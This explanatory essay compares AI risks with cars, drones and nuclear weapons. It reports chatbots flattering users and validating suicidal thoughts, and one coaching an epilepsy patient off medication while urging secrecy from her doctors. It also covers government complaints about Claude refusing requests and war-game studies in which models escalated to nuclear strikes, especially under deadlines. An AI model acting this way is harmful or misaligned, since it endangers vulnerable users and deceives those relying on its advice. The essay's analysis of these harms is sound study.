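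Material made without AI is still far more common. The IWF confirms roughly 300,000 reports of child abuse material a year, and each report can cover a page with one image or thousands. Even if every report contained only one image, the AI-made stills of 2025 would be about 1.5 per cent of the total. The real share could be lower, although analysts may also have mistaken some convincing fakes for photographs. Thiel and colleagues also found a small share in their 2023 forum study.

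AI-made abuse images often harm real children, because the face in the picture may belong to one. Report Remove, a British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves from appearing online, received 397 reports in 2025 from children who believed that someone had faked or manipulated the picture. It had already received 420 such reports in 2026 when The Free Press Journal published its article. In Britain, AI-made abuse images are illegal like any others, and adapting a model to produce them is now also a crime.

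### Photographs as evidence

Westling's account of adaptation holds up best for news pictures, because a reader who cannot tell whether an image is real can still check who published it. This helps less when the picture comes from an anonymous account, which has no reputation to lose. PetaPixel contrasts photojournalists, whose careers have ended over minor edits, with an anonymous user, who might at worst get a warning label or a ban. Readers could also check Time's cover against the original photograph, which Newsweek printed. That method works less well now because a fully generated picture has no original.

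The doubt can also help people who want to deny something true. In 2024 Donald Trump falsely accused Kamala Harris of manipulating the size of her rally crowds, and Weatherbed treats this as an early example of what happens once any picture might be fake. Westling wrote in 2019 that people could come to deny anything they had done on film. This tactic works poorly against a large rally, because thousands of witnesses with phones can contradict the denial. But someone with a single photograph of an assault and no other witness would need to show where the file came from and who had handled it, and few people keep such records.

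It is unclear how far trust in photographs has fallen. PetaPixel claims that most people now distrust what they see by default, but its evidence is a Gallup poll about trust in the news media. The share of Americans who trusted the media a great deal or a fair amount fell from 72 per cent in 1976 to 32 per cent in 2023. Most of that period came before image generators, so the poll cannot show their effect.

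### Legal answers

The United States, the European Union and a group of legal scholars have each targeted a different stage between the creation of a fake nude and its spread. The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The removal rule helps only after the image has been published, and the victim has to find it first.

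Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may sell or use such systems in the EU, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifying apps off their services. That afternoon nine of the ten leading nudifying sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The sites had drawn over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. One day is too short to judge any law, but the Grok investigations give some reason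 to doubt that enforcement will be fast. Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new ban when it could have enforced its existing rules.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose holding the companies that build image generators liable under ordinary product liability law. They argue that suing the person who made a fake rarely helps, because victims struggle to identify the maker, who usually can't afford to pay damages. Suing the platform fails in the United States because Section 230 shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Under the proposal, a generator that lets anyone create sexual images of identifiable people easily, anonymously and without leaving a trace would count as defectively designed, much like a machine sold without a guard. A court could order the company to compensate the victim or hand over its profits.

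Unlike broad bans on deepfakes, the proposal would not restrict political satire, because it concerns sexual images of identifiable people. FIRE objects that laws against political deepfakes can restrict satire, and it prefers existing remedies for specific harms, such as defamation law. Product liability is also an existing remedy, and it would give companies a reason to add safeguards before anyone gets hurt. The proposal would be less effective for open-weight models, because a court order can't add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, and the operator of an anonymous nudifying site may be as hard to find as its customers.

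## Harm to chatbot users, and the comparison with cars

When a chatbot conversation causes harm, the victim is often the user, whereas fake nudes hurt people who may never have used an image generator. People arguing about the danger to chatbot users tend to compare it with cars instead of photo editors. They make two separate arguments, and someone can accept either one and reject the other. The first is that society accepts cars because they are useful, even though they kill more than a million people a year, so it can accept chatbots too. The second is that seat belts, crash tests, licences and lawsuits made cars much safer, so AI should follow the same path.

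### Living with a dangerous product

The World Health Organization's latest estimate, published in July in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026), is 1.16 million road deaths in 2025. WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) still gives an older estimate of 1.19 million. Adhiambo (2026), in *Road crashes kill 1.34 million, injure 51 million globally annually*, reports 1.34 million deaths for 2023 from a separate project, the Global Burden of Disease study. All of these estimates are far higher than the number of deaths anyone has blamed on chatbots.

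The totals are counted very differently, though. Police and hospitals record road deaths routinely, but a chatbot-linked death usually comes to light only if a relative finds the conversation and tells a lawyer or a journalist. The public also tolerates cars only under certain conditions. Drivers need licences and insurance, and a carmaker that sold a model with faulty brakes could not defend itself by pointing out that people tolerate a million road deaths. Similarly, showing that chatbots do more good than harm overall would not excuse a defect that the company could have fixed cheaply.

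In 2023 Missy Cummings, an engineer who had advised the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, compared driverless cars with language models in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She argued that both make statistical guesses, one about the next steering movement and the other about the next word, but that "a language model may give you nonsense, a self-driving car can kill you". She counted at least 25 confirmed deaths already linked to automotive AI in the United States. She is right about the mechanics, because a chatbot's words have no physical effect until somebody acts on them. Most people notice nonsense and ignore it, but a child or someone in the middle of a delusion may not.

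### How cars became safer

Jon Decker, writing in RealClearMarkets in late 2023, uses the car's history to argue against regulating AI. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the modern seat belt in 1959, about fifty years after the Model T, and Decker credits it with saving over a million lives. He argues that no official could have imagined it, so rules written now would only delay AI's equivalent. The patient advocate e-Patient Dave makes a milder case in *Governing wildfires* (2024), where he recalls telling a conference that cars would have made no progress if governments had banned them until they had turn signals, windscreen wipers and traffic lights. One reader asked him to imagine being related to an early victim, and another objected that AI, unlike a car, can deceive its user.

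Decker is right about who invented the seat belt, but belts save lives only when people wear them. US federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, yet only about one driver in seven wore one in the early 1980s. Use rose to around nine in ten over the following decades, after states began fining people who didn't buckle up.

The global record also shows that time alone doesn't make driving safe. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which the rate of road deaths fell by more than 30 per cent between 1990 and 2023, with little of the improvement in lower-income countries. Low- and middle-income countries have about 60 per cent of the world's vehicles but 92 per cent of its road deaths, according to WHO. Seat belts and airbags are well known there, but roads, enforcement and emergency care are often worse. WHO's headline fall of 21 per cent since 2011 is also a fall in the death rate. *WHO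 new data*, from the road safety charity iRAP, gives a fall of 9 per cent in the number of deaths. The two figures are consistent because the world's population grew by about 16 per cent over the same period.

### How a chatbot learns to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or good for them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can cause it, because developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly on that model.

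Suppose two answers are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and people pick the agreeable one 60 per cent of the time. The usual formula turns preferences into rewards, r, like this:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A 60 per cent preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4. In the standard version of the next stage, the best the chatbot can do is to shift its odds of giving the agreeable answer as follows:

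new odds = old odds × e^(reward difference ÷ β)

β controls how close the chatbot stays to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a chatbot that began by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 98 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but they illustrate how a mild preference for agreement among raters can produce a chatbot that almost always agrees.

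*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found in real rating data that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check.

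Long conversations can make the problem worse, because the model computes each reply from the text so far. If a man writes that his neighbour's lights are flashing in code, the chatbot might compliment him on noticing. When he returns to the same conversation the next day with a list of flashes, that compliment is part of the model's input, which makes another encouraging reply more likely than a contradiction. He may treat each reply as fresh confirmation. Despair can build in a similar way as hopeless messages and sympathetic answers pile up, whereas a friend who heard the same messages might get worried and phone somebody.

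OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and said it was working on mitigations that would also carry over from one chat to the next. It has also said that risk that becomes clear only over time is a difficult, long-term challenge, because the signals may be subtle and scattered among ordinary messages. A filter that checks each message separately could miss them.

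### The death cases

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024 (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*). Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on the company's app, Character.AI, where users create and talk to invented characters. She alleged that the company had designed a defective and dangerous product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes how the company tried to have the claim dismissed. In May 2025 the judge let it proceed, treating the app as a product to the extent that the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

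The case never reached a jury. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January and the court dismissed the suit, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. That period ended in April. The companies also agreed to settle several other families' cases. According to Fortune (2026), they did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. So the public record shows what was alleged and that the parties agreed to settle, but it does not establish that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

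Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, they claim, citing chat logs, that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies liability and attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product. The logs can establish what the chatbot wrote, but it is much harder to establish what Adam would have done without it, and no court had decided that question as of December 2026.

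The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the court coordinated 12 cases in February. By 1 December, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The claims remain unproven, and not all of the cases concern a death.

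The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes the lawyers' summary of eight early cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Protections for children would not have covered the three adults. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) summarises the claim that ChatGPT caused the mental illness and suicide of the 23-year-old, Zane Shamblin, after the upgrade to GPT-4o. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), when Shamblin indicated at around four in the morning that it was time to end his life, the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell.

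The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI in October 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their account that Mathias first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over three months it led him from Marcus Aurelius towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias asked about ending his life on 30 March and died 23 days later.

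The family says that Lebanese police found no history of mental illness and named the conversations as a contributing factor. If the police report is confirmed, it would be rare evidence from outside the lawsuit that the conversations contributed to the harm. So far the public has heard about the report mainly from the family, whose lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the case alongside two others.

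Bad advice can also do harm more directly. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned a 25-day schedule for reducing her epilepsy medicine to nothing and urged her to hide it from her doctors. According to the complaint, the level of the drug in her body after death was a fifth of the therapeutic minimum. Doctors know a good deal about the effects of stopping that drug, so a court may find causation easier to judge here than in a suicide. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and noted that it had discontinued the model.

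Other suits concern people who never used the chatbot. One concerns a woman in Connecticut whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT had worsened his mental state. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge let a case over those deaths proceed.

Another group of lawsuits concerns the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI accepts that it closed the alleged attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged violent conversations, and that she opened a second one. According to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the victims also claim that public relations staff overruled a recommendation to tell the police, which OpenAI denies. The company has asked the court to dismiss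 the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is the better place to hear them.

Much of this litigation depends on whether a chatbot is a product. If it is, the families can rely on strict liability, under which they must prove that a defect caused the harm but not that the company was careless. One test for a defect is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company made a similar argument in October against suits over a shooting at Florida State University, and also argued that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information.

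In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), an American appeals court held that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit injuries in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable. Carmakers had argued that they had no duty to protect people in a crash the driver had caused. A family could use the court's reasoning to argue that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to protect users in despair, even if ChatGPT did not cause the despair. The family would still have to show that a better design would have made a difference.

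Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users into depending on its product. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. An accusation of misleading marketing can succeed without proof that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

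### 1.2 million people a week

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. The percentages in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Acceptable replies in OpenAI's hard tests, old and new GPT-5 |
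|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

Some people appear in more than one row. The 1.2 million figure counts people who seemed to be in distress while using ChatGPT, and would include someone the chatbot had persuaded to call a doctor. Multiplying it by the 9 per cent of replies that failed the suicide test would be misleading, because OpenAI deliberately filled that test with difficult conversations.

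The estimate is also uncertain because the signs are so rare. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease, which can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 0.10 per cent of users really are planning suicide, and the software catches 90 per cent of them. If it also wrongly flags just 0.06 per cent of everyone else, it will report 0.15 per cent. Two-fifths of the 1.2 million would then be false alarms, while the software would miss 80,000 people who needed help. (Those error rates are invented.)

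Distress figures don't show how many users would die by suicide anyway. Worldwide, roughly nine people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it shortly before they died. A death that follows a disturbing conversation is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot caused it, although the content of the conversation may make the evidence much stronger. But if ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by just 1 per cent, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year, and nobody would spot the change in national statistics.

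### Trials of companion and therapy chatbots

Experiments can separate the effect of a chatbot from the troubles that lead people to use one. Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. They randomly gave about half of them access for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group with access, where people with depression reported that their symptoms fell by about half on average. The result is encouraging, but staff monitored the conversations and could step in, which nobody does for most users of a general chatbot. Because the comparison was with a waiting list, the trial also can't show whether Therabot works better than a human therapist or a good self-help book.

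Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, can help too. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. This is good evidence of short-term relief, but it doesn't show whether people who get that relief every evening make fewer human friends over several years.

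*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment by MIT and OpenAI with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation, but let them choose how much time to spend with it. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. Because the time spent was not randomised, loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than heavier use making them lonelier.

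None of these experiments can provide much evidence about suicide. Among a thousand people at average risk, researchers would expect about 0.007 suicides in four weeks. They therefore have to measure milder outcomes, such as symptoms or loneliness, and hope that suicide risk moves in the same direction.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

Road safety has an agreed measure, deaths per kilometre travelled. A similar rate for chatbots could use messages, hours or users, but none of these works well when harm builds up over months. The causes of a crash are also easier to investigate. Cummings complained in IEEE Spectrum that people misuse a statistic blaming drivers for 94 per cent of crashes. The regulator, Cummings says, meant only that the driver's error was the last event in the chain. Investigators can still examine the lighting, the bend and the brakes. After a suicide, the last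 conversation may be the only part of the chain recorded in writing, which can make it look more decisive than it was.

Regulators also have better ways to learn about harm from cars than harm from chatbots. Cummings describes how NHTSA wrote to Tesla in 2022 after 758 complaints about cars braking for no reason. Since 2021 the agency has also ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. OpenAI has no equivalent federal duty to report a user's suicide, and it published its figures on user distress voluntarily. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a company can report only the deaths it learns about, and a chatbot's role in a death is harder to see than a car's.

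A chatbot company can also change its product for everyone almost overnight, whereas safer cars reach the roads gradually as people replace old ones. GPT-4o's flattering update reached users this way, and OpenAI withdrew it the same way. OpenAI removed the model from its consumer app altogether on 13 February 2026. A fault can therefore reach hundreds of millions of people before anyone has studied it, though a repair can reach them just as fast. Modern cars that download software updates share some of this problem.

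People who favour the analogy can reply that these are gaps in regulation, not fundamental differences between chatbots and cars. The United States had no national database of fatal crashes until 1975, and early motorists drove without licences. Governments could order chatbot companies to report deaths, give independent researchers access to records under privacy rules, and release updates gradually. California has made a start with a 2025 law requiring companion chatbot operators to report, from July 2027, how often they refer users to crisis services.

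That reply works well for reporting and updates, but less well for measurement. Engineers can repeat the same crash test, but a chatbot response that comforts one person may push another further into despair. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The closest equivalent to a crash test would be to give an update to a random half of users first and compare how many people in each half later show signs of crisis. Chatbot companies can already run that comparison, and a regulator could require them to publish the result.

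## Military use, and the comparison with drones and nuclear weapons

People who compare chatbots with armed drones usually want to show that chatbots are the lesser worry, while those who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want to show that governments are not worried enough about AI.

### The case for worrying about drones instead

Sayeed Ahmed, a consulting engineer, called ChatGPT harmless in a 2023 Daily Star column, *It’s AI powered slaughterbots, not ChatGPT, that should worry us*, and contrasted it with weapons that pick out and kill people without a human decision. His main example is Libya, where he says Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones chose and dive-bombed retreating soldiers in March 2020. The claim comes from a 2021 report by a UN expert panel, which said that such weapons had hunted the retreating forces and could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not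 say whether anyone died in an attack that no human had directed, so Ahmed expresses more certainty than the evidence supports.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, make a more careful case. They argue that autonomous weapons deserve more attention than superintelligent AI because the danger depends on fewer assumptions about future technology. They grant, for the sake of argument, that such weapons will kill no more civilians than ordinary ones. But a government that sends machines loses fewer soldiers, so it faces less opposition at home and may start wars more readily. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each war by a third but made wars twice as common, total deaths would still rise by a third.

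That is a forecast about politics, and the war in Ukraine doesn't settle it, because both armies use huge numbers of drones and still lose many soldiers. But the argument would be just as strong if chatbots didn't exist.

### What a drone has that a chatbot lacks

An armed drone does harm by combining a sensor, a decision to attack and a physical effect, usually an explosion. A text generator provides at most part of that combination.

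| System | Sensor | Who or what decides | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range drone with a pilot | Camera | The pilot | Explosive |
| Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts radars | Radar detector | Software, within an area that people chose | Explosive |
| Chatbot | None, apart from what users send it | The user, who can ignore the answer | None |
| AI agent | Whatever its tools report | The model, sometimes with a person's approval | Only through machines it can control |

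The software inside a self-guiding drone also works differently from generative AI, since it detects and follows objects rather than producing text or images. A camera sends a picture to a neural network trained on labeled examples. The network returns a box around each object it detects, with a label and score such as "truck, 0.91". Tracking software follows one box from frame to frame, and guidance software steers the drone to keep that box in the middle of the picture. Simmons-Edler and colleagues mention the Russian Lancet, which tracks its target with a small onboard Nvidia computer.

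Drones and chatbots also make different mistakes. Ahmed worries that a drone could mistake a schoolchild's backpack for a slung weapon. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests would not prevent that kind of classification error. Drones and ChatGPT use different kinds of software, so deaths or good behavior from one are not evidence about the other.

Chatbots and drones can be combined. Many chatbots can now describe a truck in a photograph, and an agent with access to a drone's controls could direct its flight. Large models usually need more computing power than a small drone carries, but they could run on a computer at base. It is therefore more useful to ask what a chatbot is connected to than whether it is as dangerous as a drone.

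### Civilian casualties in Ukraine

The recorded harm from drones is far larger and far better documented than that from chatbots. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) gives these verified figures for October. The row for other causes is the remainder.

| Weapon | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
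| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Aerial glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Other causes | 35 | 162 | 8% |
| Total | 372 | 1,981 | 100% |

The mission counts long-range drones together with missiles, so the share of casualties caused by drones could be between 19 and 74 per cent. Casualties from short-range drones are easier to track over time. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that these drones killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, or about ten deaths a month. They killed 64 civilians in May 2026, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), and 68 in October. The deaths in those two months are equal to a third of the total recorded from February 2022 to April 2025.

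The true numbers are probably higher, because the monitors have little access to occupied territory. Russian authorities reported that weapons of all kinds killed at least 90 people there in October, and 59 in Russia, but the mission could not verify most of these reports. The counts also don't measure marginal risk, because an army without drones might have fired shells at some of the same streets. Older methods remain deadly. On 2 November, several bombs hit a school where people had gathered for aid, and Ukrainian authorities put the dead at 72, according to the mission's *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (2026).

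These figures don't record who or what chose the target, which is their largest gap for an argument about AI. A pilot watching live video steers the typical short-range drone. If a pilot sees a cyclist and attacks anyway, the casualty is the result of the pilot's decision and isn't evidence about machine intelligence. Such a case also shows that human control does not by itself protect civilians.

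### How much the weapons decide for themselves

Radio jamming explains much of the military interest in autonomy. A piloted drone is useless once the enemy jams its radio link, unless software can finish the attack. In the simplest version, the pilot selects a truck and the software only steers the drone the rest of the way. In a more autonomous version, the drone searches an area, finds a truck itself and attacks it. Manufacturers can describe both versions as "AI-powered".

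Weapons of the second kind exist. Loitering munitions are single-use drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a count of at least 24 models in 16 countries. The Harpy can attack a radar whose exact position nobody knew at launch. The specifications of the Kargu-2 and at least 14 other models suggest that they can follow or attack individual people without operator involvement.

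A weapon's specification is evidence of a hazard because it shows what the weapon may be able to do, but governments and manufacturers are often vague about whether soldiers have used these modes in battle. The paper dates from 2024, so it can't show how far autonomy has spread since. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also distrust the reassuring phrase "human in the loop", which once suggested a person steering by remote control but can now mean someone who presses a "go" button with little idea of what the software has found or why. They want governments to publish how autonomous each weapon is, which would at least let outsiders check claims like Ahmed's.

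### Where language models come in

Military staff use generative models mostly as office software. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise 300 reports about a port. In one report, a fisherman's cousin thinks he saw missile launchers in warehouse 6. The summary says "launchers reported in warehouse 6". A second officer asks the model to list possible targets from the summary, and it includes the warehouse. A third asks for a plan of attack, and the model works out routes, timing and weapons. The commander receives a plan that doesn't mention that the evidence was one man's uncertain sighting. By leaving out that doubt, the model has helped to put the warehouse in danger, even though it hasn't fired a weapon.

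The same model might save the warehouse by finding a line on page 214 about families sheltering there, which a tired analyst had missed. Human staff also leave out caveats. In 2002, American officials published a version of their intelligence on Iraqi weapons with many of the doubts removed. A model mainly adds speed. If officers can properly check 50 proposed targets a day and software gives them 500, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention, even if the software is at least as accurate as the people it replaced.

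There is little public evidence of actual use. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it launched GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial models for tasks such as research and preparing documents. These announcements confirm that military staff have access to the models, but not that anyone has used them to choose a target. Governments are least likely to announce the most sensitive uses. Some further details have become public through litigation between the Department and one of its suppliers.

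### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Isenberg (2026), in *Anthropic Beat the Pentagon in Court*, traces the dispute to Anthropic's refusal to drop a ban on autonomous weapons from its terms for Claude. Anthropic also wanted to keep a limit on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued publicly that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human oversight. The Department of War wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the model could support. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the Department's concern that people could die if the model refused requests during an operation.

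On 3 March 2026 the Department used two separate laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets it keep a company's products out of military contracts. Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled the first designation unlawful and found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly.

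In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result. On 25 September it upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person". The Washington majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. It also concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views on AI safety.

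Steptoe reports two examples from the government's evidence. Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped a claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, and the California judgment on the other designation still stood.

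Neither court had to decide whether a language model can safely control a weapon. Anthropic's limit is meant to prevent a model from attacking the wrong people, while the Department is concerned that a model could stop working when soldiers depend on it. A model's refusal to act can prevent the first failure but cause the second. Testing could show how often each failure happens, but it can't settle who should have the final say over a lawful use.

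### War games with language models

Several researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they start wars. In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight nations, each controlled by a copy of the same model. Most of the models they tried, which are now several generations old, escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

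In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower in 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signaled what it intended, and then privately chose what it would do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the move.

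Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, however badly it was losing.

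GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when games had a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. In one game it seemed cautious for 18 turns, then on the 19th ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited", which the accident rule turned into all-out war. A safety test that used only games without a deadline would have made the model look far more restrained than it was.

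The 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use may be too high. Payne placed the options on a numerical scale and seems to have counted every action at 450 or above as tactical use. But a threat of strategic strikes scores 850, even though it involves no launch, and Claude described that option as "staying below actual nuclear use". Some games may therefore have been counted because of a threat alone.

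A rate per game also sounds more alarming than a rate per decision. The 21 games lasted 329 turns, so an average game contained about 31 decisions by the two players together. If each decision had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, independently of the others, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be

1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 96 per cent.

This is only an illustration, because moves in a real game depend on one another. But it shows that a model could choose something else nine times out of ten and still lead to a headline like Payne's.

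*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured single decisions instead. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied which real country was making the decision. They asked eight models every version of each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose actual use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers.

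The answers were also the same in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, though only the order of the options changed. One calm answer would therefore be a poor guide to what the model would recommend to an officer the next time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike.

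None of this shows what a real command system would do. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and they had victory conditions, so a model that conceded ground was losing a game. Some instructions told the model that the opportunity might not come again. There were no generals to object or allies to consult, and no lives were at stake. The models may have been imitating the strategy books and thrillers in their training data, in which someone usually launches a nuclear weapon. Payne's games also had no human players for comparison, who might also have been aggressive in the same position. A separate study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a fictional US–China crisis. It found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that small changes to the scenario altered the models' choices.

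The experiments are better evidence that a staff officer should not assume a model that is polite in chat will recommend restraint in a crisis, or give the same recommendation if asked again.

### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

The nuclear comparison is popular among people who want strict international rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

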